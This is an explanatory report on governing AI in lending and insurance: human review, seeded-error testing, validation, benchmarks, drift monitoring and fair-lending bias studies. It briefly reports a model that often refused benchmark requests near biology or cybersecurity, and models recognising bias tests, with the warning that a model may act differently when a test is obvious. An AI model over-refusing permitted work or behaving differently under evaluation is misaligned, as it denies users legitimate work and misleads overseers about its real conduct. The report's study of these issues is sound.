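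Reviewers could also make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The credit officer would read the bakery's accounts, record a decision and the main reason for it, and only then open the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, tested similar measures and found that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance on AI. Deciding first also keeps the officer's skills in use. The drawback is that the officer does the whole job, so the AI saves little time. At 12 minutes a case, judging all 1,000 claims first would take 200 hours a day, while judging the 100 with the most at stake would take 20.

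For generative AI, putting the evidence beside each statement often helps most. If a summary states that a driver injured her left wrist in March, a click should open the page of the medical report that records the injury. The reviewer can then check the statement in a few seconds instead of searching through 60 pages. Reviewers still have to open the page, because a system can cite one that doesn't support the statement. Links also don't show what the summary leaves out, so before refusing a claim, the adjuster should look through the record itself for anything that supports it.

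Evidence of this kind, such as a link to a medical report, lets reviewers check whether a statement is true. An explanation of how a model weighed each factor helps only if reviewers know which weights are unacceptable and have a reason to act on that knowledge. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how much gender counted towards an applicant's grade, and they followed the discriminatory model anyway.

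The errors that a first reviewer misses are usually the hard ones, so a second reviewer will often miss them too. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, eight of the 50 errors would get through, compared with 20 after one review. But if the second person catches only a quarter of the errors that the first one missed, 15 get through, at twice the cost. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may also check less carefully, so the software should hide it. A second review is probably worth paying for only when a decision is very large or hard to reverse.

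Limiting each reviewer's caseload does more good than setting a minimum review time. Reviewers who are expected to handle 40 cases an hour can't spend three minutes on each, whatever the procedure requires. A minimum time, such as 90 seconds before a case can be approved, prevents the most blatant approvals without checking, but it can't make anyone read. Reviewers may open several files at once and wait. The timing records are more useful than the minimum itself, because a four-second approval is strong evidence that nobody opened the file. This is one reason rapid claim denials attract suspicion.

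The claims insurer could sensibly check every refusal alongside the evidence, have reviewers judge the most serious cases first, and check a random sample of everything else. It should then find out whether this works.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that a firm deliberately places among real cases to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. The firm might take a correct summary of a medical file and change a date, insert a diagnosis or delete the paragraph that supports the claim. Because the firm knows about every seeded error, it can count the ones reviewers miss, which it can't do with natural errors.

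Suppose an insurer seeds 40 errors over a month and its reviewers catch 26. The observed detection rate is 65%, but chance can shift the result considerably in a sample of 40. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 50% to 78%. In a queue with 50 errors a day, reviewers could therefore miss between about 11 and 25 of them. If the insurer seeded 160 errors and reviewers caught the same 65%, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 72%.

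The insurer can learn from forty planted errors that its review misses many errors, but it can't use them to rank employees. With eight reviewers, each would see about five planted errors, and the difference between catching three and catching four is too small to show who reviews better. If managers punish the lower score, reviewers will also learn to look for the planted errors.

Seeded errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because errors that are easy to spot will overstate how many real ones reviewers catch. The best source is a file of errors the firm has already found. The firm should report the catch rate for each type of error, because reviewers who catch nine in ten wrong totals might catch only two in ten omissions, and an average would hide that. Staff should know that seeding happens but not which cases contain seeded errors. Software must block any payment, refusal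 or letter based on a seeded case, and someone must keep a list of the seeded errors so that none stays in a customer's file.

The same exercise should include cases that an expert has confirmed as correct, to measure how often reviewers make good outputs worse. That rate is also part of the calculation.

Seeding works best where the right answer is clear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that oversight under the EU's AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that people can disagree about whether an outcome was fair. This makes it hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision, and according to the paper, expert testimony is the only viable way to do so for now. A lender can reduce this problem by writing down in advance which outcomes reviewers should override, such as a refusal based mainly on nationality. This gives reviewers the guidance that the bankers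 in the experiment asked for, and the lender a standard to test them against.

### What override rates can and can't tell

How often people override the system is not a reliable measure of quality on its own, although managers are tempted to use it because most review software already records it. An override rate of 1% might mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, while a rate of 20% might mean that reviewers are catching many errors or that they distrust a good system and are making its results worse.

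Even an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching the errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 assessments are wrong and reviewers override 50, a rate of 5%. They may have corrected all the errors. They may also have corrected five, missed 45 and made 45 correct assessments wrong, which would leave 90 errors.

To tell these apart, an expert has to recheck samples of both overridden and accepted cases, ideally without knowing which is which. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, as well as override patterns that suggest the agent is badly out of line with what the firm wants. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating. If overrides drop by half in the week after a manager raises the daily target, reviewers are probably checking less carefully.

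Overrides can also reflect people's biases. The Joint Research Centre's participants overrode a fair model in favour of the applicants they preferred, so a lender should compare overrides across groups of customers where the law lets it hold the data. This comparison matters even more if the firm uses overrides to improve the system, as the FSB suggests, because a bank that retrains a credit model on unchecked overrides could teach the model its officers' prejudices.

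### The dispute over human-in-the-loop

Some regulators now consider checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have before AI. The article attributes this view to executives of the Bank of England and the FSB, though another version names IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

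The Bank of England had heard similar doubts from firms. Jakubowski (2026) reported in February, in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, that industry participants saw established controls under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) quotes a conclusion from the Bank's roundtables with firms that traditional validation, the expert assessment of whether a model works, "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread. Firms save money if regulators expect fewer manual checks, so their testimony deserves some scepticism. According to QA Financial, participants in the late-2025 roundtables broadly supported the existing framework, and many saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

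The arithmetic and the limited view of any one reviewer both support the officials. Suppose a vendor's update raises the share of claims that a system refuses from 8% to 11%. A reviewer who handles 130 files a day sees about four more refusals than usual, and each may look defensible. Someone who watches all 1,000 claims sees 30 more and can ask what changed. That person can also compare refusal rates between groups of customers, add reviewers when the queue grows, and stop the system, none of which a reviewer can do by checking single files more carefully.

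The process owner needs control over what causes errors. In a claims department, that means the system's settings, the vendor's updates, the reviewers' caseload and the results of the seeded tests. If the IT department controls the first two and a cost-cutting programme determines the third, the owner is responsible in name only. The process still needs an owner when a second AI system does the checks. Shaping Tomorrow reports that IOSCO's May 2026 guidance noted experiments with AI that oversees other AI, along with rising concern about who controls and answers for it. Under the FSB's draft, firms and individuals stay accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

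There is still a strong case for individual review. The Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable in credit lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a bakery's sales may have collapsed for two months because the council dug up the road outside. A credit officer can ask about that and discount it, while a model given only the bank statements may not. Monitoring the whole process can reveal that a system is wrong about too many small businesses, but usually after it has refused some of them, and even an acceptable average error rate can include businesses that were wrongly refused.

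The law also limits how far a firm can remove people from decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues note that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and that the AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The FSB's final guidance also gives individual approval more weight than the draft did.

So the officials are right that checking outputs is inadequate on its own, but a firm should still review individual decisions where an error would be serious and the reviewer has time, evidence or knowledge that the system lacks. Elsewhere, it will often get more from the same hours by checking samples and fixing the causes of the errors it finds. The process owner should decide which decisions get individual review and have test results to justify the choice.

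Some reviews will fail those tests. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, written while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm. If an insurer's adjusters catch only 12 of 40 seeded errors, the insurer should judge the claims system almost as if nobody were checking it. If it would not run the system unchecked, it should restrict what the system does, or return the work to people, until a redesigned review passes the test.

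## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

When reviewers miss many errors, customers depend on the system making few of them. To test how often it makes errors, a firm has to write down exactly what the system is for. "Summarises medical records" is too vague. If the stated use is "summarises English-language medical records of up to 60 pages for adjusters deciding injury claims", testers know which records to use and which mistakes matter. Managers can also see when employees start using the system for something else.

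### Validating a conventional model

Validation is the expert assessment of whether a model works. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators divide it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. All three apply to the model that scores the bakery's chance of default.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines why the developers chose the model's inputs, what they assumed, and whether the loans in their data resemble the ones the bank makes now. If the model is too complex to follow, the validator can estimate how much each input affects the score, or compare the model with others.

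Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default within a year, about 40 of them should have defaulted. The test cannot cover applicants the bank refused. It should use borrowers whose records the developers did not use to build the model, preferably from a later period, because a model can fit old data closely and still predict badly for new customers.

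Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The independent experts who provide effective challenge should be able to question all of this work. The regulators care more about the rigour of the review than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation, but they warn about conflicting incentives between model builders and validators.

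Banks normally validate a model before its first use. The regulators accept that an urgent need may justify an earlier launch, if the bank tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that launches early should also set a date by which the model must pass validation or be withdrawn, because the exception could otherwise become permanent.

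The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the bank's existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model was not consistently better, including on stability. Its training data did not represent the data it would handle in use, and its greater complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model. The FSB gives no figures, so it is hard to say how close the decision was. The bank compared the new model with one that already worked, a much harder test than checking whether it performs well on its own.

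### What changes with generative AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, but most of its logic still applies. A firm needs to state the system's purpose, test it before launch, have independent reviewers challenge it and monitor it afterwards, although the tests have to be different for generative AI.

A summary has no single right answer, so testers can list the facts it must contain and the mistakes it must not make. *Finance Agent v2*, a financial research test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, uses this method. Each question has a set of checks, and an answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. For a medical summary, the dealbreakers might include an invented diagnosis or a missing injury.

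Marking thousands of summaries takes experts a long time, so many testers use a second AI model as the grader. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) warn in *ValueBlindBench* that an unvalidated grader may reward answers for being long, sounding confident or imitating the marking criteria.

Even a good AI grader may be too inaccurate to measure rare errors. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that agreed with a human expert on more than 95% of cases in samples of 100. A grader that is wrong 5% of the time would misgrade about 15 of 300 summaries. If only three of the 300 contained a serious error, the grader's mistakes would far outnumber them. A firm can use an AI grader to sort the outputs, but experts should check every serious error it reports and a sample of the outputs it passes.

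The FSB notes that a small change to a prompt, the instruction given to a language model, can change the output significantly. Testers should therefore phrase the same request in several ways. They should also run the same case several times, because two customers with identical claims could get different answers. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, it will get the same case right three times in a row only 73% of the time.

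Finally, the insurer is testing the whole summariser, which includes the model, the prompt, the software that finds the relevant pages, and any tools the model can use. The insurer probably can't inspect how the vendor trained the model, but it can ask whether the page-finding software reads handwritten notes.

Some of the answers credited to a model may come from other models. In the tests for Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), two other Anthropic models handled some tasks because Fable 5.1 often refused requests close to biology or cybersecurity. Counting those tasks as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%, but it cut the score on one technical test from 22.90% to 10.69%. A bank that bought Fable 5.1 without the other two models would have a different system from the one Vals AI tested, so it should test the complete system, set up as its staff will use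 it.

### Building a test from past cases

The insurer could draw 300 injury claims at random from the past year, then add a separate group of rare and difficult ones, such as files that mix up two patients' records. It should estimate the error rate from the random claims only and use the difficult ones to find where the system fails.

Experts who have not seen the AI's summaries then decide what a correct summary of each file must contain. The adjuster's original notes are a poor answer key because they can contain mistakes, and the system would lose marks for not repeating them.

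Before the test, the insurer has to define a serious error and decide how many it will accept. For the summariser, a serious error could be any mistake that might change whether the insurer pays or how much. The FSB also prefers thresholds set before the results come in. A team that is keen to launch can usually find reasons to accept a 3% error rate if it sets the threshold afterwards.

The developers should not see the test cases. If they do, and they fix the system until it passes, the insurer will know only that it works on those 300 files and will need new ones to test it again.

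The insurer should also measure how well its adjusters currently do the same job by marking their notes on the 300 files to the same standard. Suppose the adjusters made serious errors in nine files and the system made them in three different files. If the two were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven, so the insurer would need more cases before it could say that the system is better. If adjusters will review the summaries, the insurer should also test the reviewed versions, because the errors left after review are the ones that affect customers.

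### What 300 clean cases prove

If the system makes no serious errors in the 300 random cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%. If p is the true rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. When a test finds no errors, three divided by the number of cases gives roughly the highest error rate that the test can't rule out at that confidence level.

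The table shows the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence and what it would mean for an insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day.

| Random cases tested | Serious errors found | True rate could be up to | Serious errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |

A limit of 1% may be fine for summaries that an adjuster checks against the record. Ten wrong refusals a day would be far too many for a system that refuses claims by itself, so the insurer would need a much larger test or a person to approve refusals.

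The calculation also applies only to the kinds of case in the sample. If six of the 300 files contain handwritten notes and the system handles all six correctly, its serious error rate on such files could still be as high as 39%. The extra group of difficult cases should include enough of them to give a useful estimate of that rate.

### Running in parallel and launching in stages

After the system passes tests on past cases, the insurer can run it in parallel with its adjusters on new claims as they arrive. The system's output goes into a log that the adjusters can't see, and they decide the claims as usual. This can reveal problems that tests on tidy old files miss, such as blurred uploads, slow responses or a rush of claims after a storm.

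An expert then looks at the cases where the system and the adjusters disagreed. The expert should also check some cases where they agreed, since both can be wrong. Banks can run a similar comparison using what the FSB calls a challenger model, a new or retrained model that they test against the one in use.

A launch in stages limits the damage from anything the tests missed. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and 2% of the system's outputs are seriously wrong. If the insurer starts by using the system on 5% of claims, it will get about one serious error a day instead of 20. Adjusters might check every output at this stage, before the insurer expands the system to a quarter of claims and then to all of them. Before each expansion, someone outside the project team should confirm that the results met the agreed threshold. The insurer also needs to be able to return to the previous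 stage.

After launch, the thresholds for investigating errors have to distinguish real deterioration from chance. Suppose experts recheck 200 random cases a week, and the accepted rate of serious errors is 1%, or about two a week. If the insurer investigates whenever they find five or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. If the true rate triples to 3%, the insurer has about a 72% chance of detecting the increase in any given week. Lowering the threshold to four raises that chance to about 85%, but false alarms then come about every seven weeks.

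The firm should assign an action and a named person to each threshold. The FSB suggests more testing and closer monitoring for mild concerns, and updating, redeveloping or retiring the system after poor results. In the meantime, the firm can add human review or limit the system to lower-risk work. The FSB warns that such measures are often temporary, so the firm still has to fix the cause.

### What public benchmarks can tell a firm

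A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. It can help a bank or insurer choose which systems to test on its own cases.

The newest finance scores are in Vals AI's *Vals Index*, updated on 25 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the 15 models in the detailed results, with 69.5% on Finance Agent v2.1 and 77.4% on a test of building financial models in Excel.

Finance Agent tests models on the work of a junior analyst, mainly answering hard questions about public companies from their filings. Scores vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On the previous version, which Vals AI retired in October, the best score was 84.8% for analysing earnings but 34.5% for financial modelling. The strongest model got every detail right on just over half the questions.

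The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests models on workbooks that would take a human expert at least five hours to build. In its October results, the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers when building workbooks from scratch. A formula can point to the right cells and still give a wrong answer if one of those cells is wrong, so a reviewer who checks only the formulas will miss these errors.

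Dsouza and colleagues at Snorkel AI, a data company, built the most realistic of the insurance tests with the help of qualified underwriters. They invented a commercial insurer with its own rules and a database, and gave AI assistants 300 tasks, such as deciding whether the insurer should consider an applicant or what limits to set. The assistants had to look up information and question a simulated underwriter who revealed only a little at a time.

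The 13 models got between 30% and about 90% of the tasks right. Success fell by up to 20% when the researchers required a model to get the same task right repeatedly. The models all date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

The models' errors are more useful than their ranking. Between 58% and 66% of the time, two of the smaller models recommended insurance products that did not appear in the insurer's guidelines. They were drawing on general knowledge of insurance instead of the insurer's rules. A firm can find this fault only by testing with its own rules, because no public benchmark contains them.

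China's Central University of Finance and Economics tested models more broadly, with 14,430 insurance questions. According to *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), models were weakest at actuarial work, writing copy that complies with the rules, and reasoning about decisions. Models built for insurance suited the work better than general-purpose ones.

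A high benchmark score doesn't show that a system is fit for a particular firm, partly because scores depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.7 got 64.37% on *Finance Agent v1.1* and 51.51% on the harder second version. A test can also stop being useful while models still make many errors on it. In August, Vals AI retired *CorpFin*, a test of reading long credit agreements, because scores had levelled off, although the best was only 73.19%. A bank that saw the test described as "saturated" might wrongly conclude that AI could read its loan contracts reliably.

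A low score doesn't rule a system out either. The bakery's lender might need a system only to copy turnover from a standard tax form, which is far easier than comparing several companies' filings. The lender's own test would show whether the system can copy the figure.

### Noticing drift

Drift can happen in two ways. The cases may change, for example when a bank starts lending online and attracts younger businesses than its model has seen before. Or the cases may look the same but turn out differently. If energy prices double, a bakery may be much more likely to default than last year's borrowers with the same accounts.

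Loan defaults can take a year or more to appear, so a bank that waits for them will discover problems late. It can watch for earlier signs, such as changes in applicants' characteristics, in missing data or in the share of applicants in each score band. Many lenders summarize the changes across score bands in a population stability index. For each band, they subtract the old share of applicants from the new one, multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and then add up the results for all bands. If the low-, medium- and high-risk bands go from 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants to 35%, 30% and 35%, the index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the distribution is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted substantially.

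This index measures a change in scores, which might be harmless. For example, the bank may have launched a product for riskier borrowers. The index also does not detect the energy-price problem, because the accounts and scores look the same while defaults rise. The bank therefore still has to compare predictions with outcomes, and it can use early missed payments while it waits for defaults.

A generative system can become less accurate even if the model doesn't change. For example, if a hospital adopts a new report format, the page-finding software may start missing the diagnosis. Experts who regularly check recent summaries will catch this, but rerunning the original 300 files won't, because they are all in the old format.

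### Retesting after a change

A firm should retest a system whenever the vendor updates the model or anyone changes the prompt, the tools or the documents the system searches. The firm should also add test cases for each new product or group of customers.

Hebbia, which makes AI software for investment analysis, tests each new Claude model against the one it would replace, according to *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article by Claude's developer, Anthropic. Hebbia runs some of these tests through its complete agent system. That is good practice, but a bank that buys the software still has to test it on its own documents. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says banks need to have conventional vendor models validated and to monitor their results, even if the models' code and data are secret.

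The firm should compare the old and new versions case by case, since an unchanged average can hide new errors. Suppose each version makes six serious errors in 600 cases, but five of the new version's errors are in cases that the old one got right. Reviewers who have learned where the old version goes wrong will look in the wrong places. If the firm has also changed its AI grader, it needs to regrade the old outputs with the new grader before comparing the versions.

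Vendors sometimes update their systems without warning. The contract determines whether they have to give notice, but the firm can also run the same 50 cases every week and look for changes. Generative systems' answers vary from run to run, so the firm should first measure how much they normally differ.

### When monitoring changes nothing

A monitoring report that has shown no problems for a year may mean that the system is excellent, that the thresholds are too loose, or that nobody is checking the sample properly. With a true error rate of 1%, the insurer's threshold of five errors in 200 cases should cause two or three false alarms a year, and the chance of a year with none is only about 6%. A year without alarms therefore suggests that the true rate is well below 1% or that the checks are failing. To find out which, a second expert can recheck some of the cases that passed.

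The insurer can also test its alarms. It could feed altered data into a copy of the monitoring software, so that the refusal rate appears to rise from 8% to 11%, and time how long someone takes to respond.

Records of what people did after an alert are better evidence of control than monitoring reports. They might show that the insurer rewrote a prompt, lowered a payment limit or postponed an expansion. If an insurer had 30 alerts in a year and changed nothing, either most were false alarms and it should have fixed the thresholds, or it ignored real problems.

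## Underwriting and pricing

A credit model can pass the accuracy tests in the previous section and still treat one group of customers unfairly, because an average over all borrowers can hide what happens to some of them. A lender or insurer therefore also has to check which customers are refused and which pay more.

### From application to loan decision

Many credit models give each fact about the applicant a weight, add up the weights and convert the total into a probability of default. Suppose a bank's model for small firms starts at −3.0. It adds 1.2 if the firm missed a payment in the past year, adds 0.8 if debt payments take up more than 40% of its cash flow, and subtracts 0.5 if the firm has traded for at least five years. A bakery that wants £60,000 for an oven has missed no payments but meets the other two conditions, so its total is −2.7. The formula 1 / (1 + e^2.7) turns that into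 a 6.3% chance of default within a year. More complex models combine the facts in less obvious ways, but they also produce a probability.

The bank then needs cut-offs. Suppose it automatically approves applicants whose probability of default is below 5%, refuses those above 12%, and sends everyone in between, including the bakery, to a credit officer. The probability also affects the interest rate. If the bank expects to lose 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, its expected loss is 6.3% × 40%, or about 2.5% of the loan a year. Adding 4% for the bank's own borrowing, 1% for running costs and 1% for profit gives a rate of 8.5%.

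Now suppose the software that reads the bakery's statements mistakes a cancelled direct debit for a missed payment. The model calculates correctly from the wrong input, so the total rises to −1.5 and the chance of default to 18%. The bank then refuses the loan automatically, without a credit officer seeing the file.

### Where language models come in

A language model can read the documents, write the credit memo or recommend a decision. Each of these uses needs its own check, and so do the score and the cut-off.

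| Step | Likely error | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | A wrong or misclassified figure | Someone compares the figures that could change the decision with the source page |
| Scoring | A fault that affects every applicant of one type | Validators test the model across many cases and groups |
| Credit memo | A missing fact or an unsupported argument | The officer reads the accounts and follows links to the evidence |
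| Recommendation | The officer agrees without thinking | The officer records a decision before seeing it |
| Automatic refusal | Nobody sees the mistake | An officer rechecks refusals near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest |

Language models still make many mistakes with bank statements. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 188 tasks based on questions real users had asked a mortgage chatbot, such as which deposits count as large. The statements were synthetic but followed patterns in 300 real ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for imperfect lists. When asked for a list of transactions, it never left one out, but about a third of the time it included at least one that didn't belong. Newer models may do better.

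Asking the model again won't catch most of these errors. If Gemini got a question wrong for one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong for a second set as it was if it had got it right for the first. The mistakes came mostly from consistent misunderstandings, such as treating every wire transfer as international. A lender can find these by testing each type of question, then have a person answer the types the model gets wrong.

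AI can also introduce bias when it reads documents, before any model scores the applicant. The researchers added deposits from people and companies with names in various languages, and asked the seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged 16% of the deposits from English names and 74% of those from non-English names. Four of the models flagged every deposit from a name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. If a lender demands extra paperwork for foreign deposits, some applicants would have to explain domestic deposits because of the sender's name.

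There is less reason to let a language model do the scoring. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by the Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models typically did worse than established credit models on data already in tables. The researchers expect lenders to combine the two, with a language model extracting facts from text for a conventional model to use. Any bias in the extraction would then pass into the score.

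### Proxy discrimination

Proxy discrimination means treating a protected group unequally by using a variable that stands in for group membership. A lender may leave race out of its data and still use the applicant's postcode, first name or college, which can all indicate race. A complex model can also combine several variables into a proxy for race, even if each reveals little individually.

Checking whether a variable predicts default among borrowers of the same race is more useful than removing every variable correlated with race. Removing them all would leave almost nothing, since income and credit history are correlated with race too. Suppose borrowers from one postcode default more often than others. If the difference remains when the lender compares white borrowers only with each other, and Black borrowers only with each other, the postcode contains some real information about risk.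 If the difference disappears within each group, the model was using the postcode as a substitute for race.

Even a variable that passes this test may be unfair or unlawful. For example, a student lender might score applicants partly on the default rate among former students of their college. That rate may well predict defaults, but using it penalises careful borrowers for other people's defaults.

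### What an approval ratio shows

The simplest test for unequal outcomes compares approval rates. If a lender approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the ratio is 0.75. In 1978, US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Many lenders borrowed the rule, although it isn't a legal threshold for credit.

A ratio of 0.75 shows that the outcomes differ, but its reliability depends on the sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.98. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 0.69 to 0.82, so even 2,000 applications are not enough to tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

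The ratio also can't show why the outcomes differ. Suppose the lender approves 75% of low-risk applicants and 25% of high-risk ones, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second are low-risk, the lender will approve 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. It has treated people at the same risk level identically, which might clear it, but the way it measured risk might be biased. The gap in US mortgage refusals is a real case of this kind. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, risk factors that researchers can observe explain all but one to two percentage points of the gap. The paper attributes at least some of the rest to risk factors that they can't observe.

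A good ratio can be just as misleading. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for the most common type of home-purchase loan, according to federal data quoted in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Counting everyone else as approved gives a ratio of 0.89, which passes the 0.8 test, although lenders refused Black applicants almost three times as often. When approval rates are high, a lender should compare refusal rates as well. It should also compare interest rates, since a group can be approved as often as others and still be charged more.

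Many firms don't know which group each customer belongs to. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask consumers their race, so testers estimate it from names and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the estimates place a random 20% of each in the other, true approval rates of 45% and 60% will appear as 48% and 57%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a lender that should have investigated passes the test. The problem also exists in the UK, where government work cited in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) identified missing demographic data as a major barrier to detecting bias in AI.

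### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the ratio is poor, the lender can look for another model that predicts defaults about as well with a smaller gap. Such models often exist because many combinations of variables and settings can be almost equally accurate overall but rank individual applicants differently.

The search starts with the variables that contribute most to the gap. Developers can remove them one at a time, replace them with more direct measures of ability to pay, or change how much the model relies on them. They can also train the model to reduce the gap and the prediction errors together. Software can produce hundreds of candidate models this way. Developers use group membership to compare the candidates, but the model doesn't receive it when scoring an applicant.

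Suppose 5,000 people from each of two groups apply. The current model approves 3,000 from the first group and 2,250 from the second, a ratio of 0.75, and 210 of the approved borrowers default. An alternative approves 2,900 and 2,350, a ratio of 0.81, and 215 default. The difference of five defaults could easily be due to chance, so the lender would find it hard to defend the current model on accuracy. Both models approve the same total number of loans, so the 100 additional approvals in the second group mean 100 fewer in the first.

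The lender should then test its chosen model on applications not used in the search. The best of several hundred candidates will have scored well partly by chance, and some of its advantage usually disappears on new data. The lender should also record which candidates it rejected and why, because a regulator may ask why it kept a model with a larger gap.

Nobody has settled how much accuracy a lender should give up when choosing an alternative model. The civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the models of Upstart, a US online lender, and ended its work in 2024 without agreement on when a loss of accuracy makes an alternative model unacceptable. A firm should set its own limit before searching for alternative models, in money as well as statistics. If five more borrowers default and the firm loses £3,000 on each, the total is £15,000, which a credit committee can weigh more easily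 than a change in the third decimal place of an accuracy score.

### Experiments with language models as underwriters

Lenders rarely let a general-purpose language model decide mortgage applications, but several experiments have tested whether an applicant's race would affect the model's decisions. Researchers submit the same application twice, changing only a sign of the applicant's race, and compare the answers.

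The best-known study is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024). They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US loan applications from 2022, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores. For an average-sized loan, a Black applicant with a score of 654 would have paid about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white applicant.

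Adding the instruction to "use no bias" to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points. This result may not apply to current models or real lending, because GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old and the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, which a real lender wouldn't do. Many people still took it as evidence that a sentence in the prompt could solve most of the problem.

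In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) used a less direct signal, the applicant's university. They gave five open models from 2024 simulated mortgage applications from graduates of either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which is overwhelmingly white and Mormon. Supplying more financial details generally shrank the gaps between the two groups, but even with full details, the models charged Howard graduates between 0.01 and 0.16 percentage points more on average. The two universities differ in much more than race, so this is weaker evidence of racial bias than the GPT-4 Turbo result.

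Two experiments from 2026 found no significant gap when only names differed. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of applications with typically Black or white names, and it treated both groups alike. But the model still encoded the racial difference internally, and when the researchers amplified that signal, almost all the decisions they targeted flipped. A bank that retrains such a model for its own use should therefore repeat the bias test, even if the original model passed.

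The other experiment, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), used five larger and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate, approve and rank applicants for credit, jobs and medical care. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. However, the credit tests used only 12 basic profiles and couldn't rule out a small penalty when models ranked borrowers against each other. The models also nearly always identified the exercise as a bias test when the applications differed only by name. A model may behave differently when a test is obvious, so a bank should hide its test cases among realistic, varied applications.

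Agarwal and colleagues reached a much less reassuring result in November 2026. They took 8,373 applications from mostly Black, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods in five US states and made a copy of each that kept everything about the applicant the same but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly white one with similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open models refused the originals significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

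The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore demographics | Told to act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

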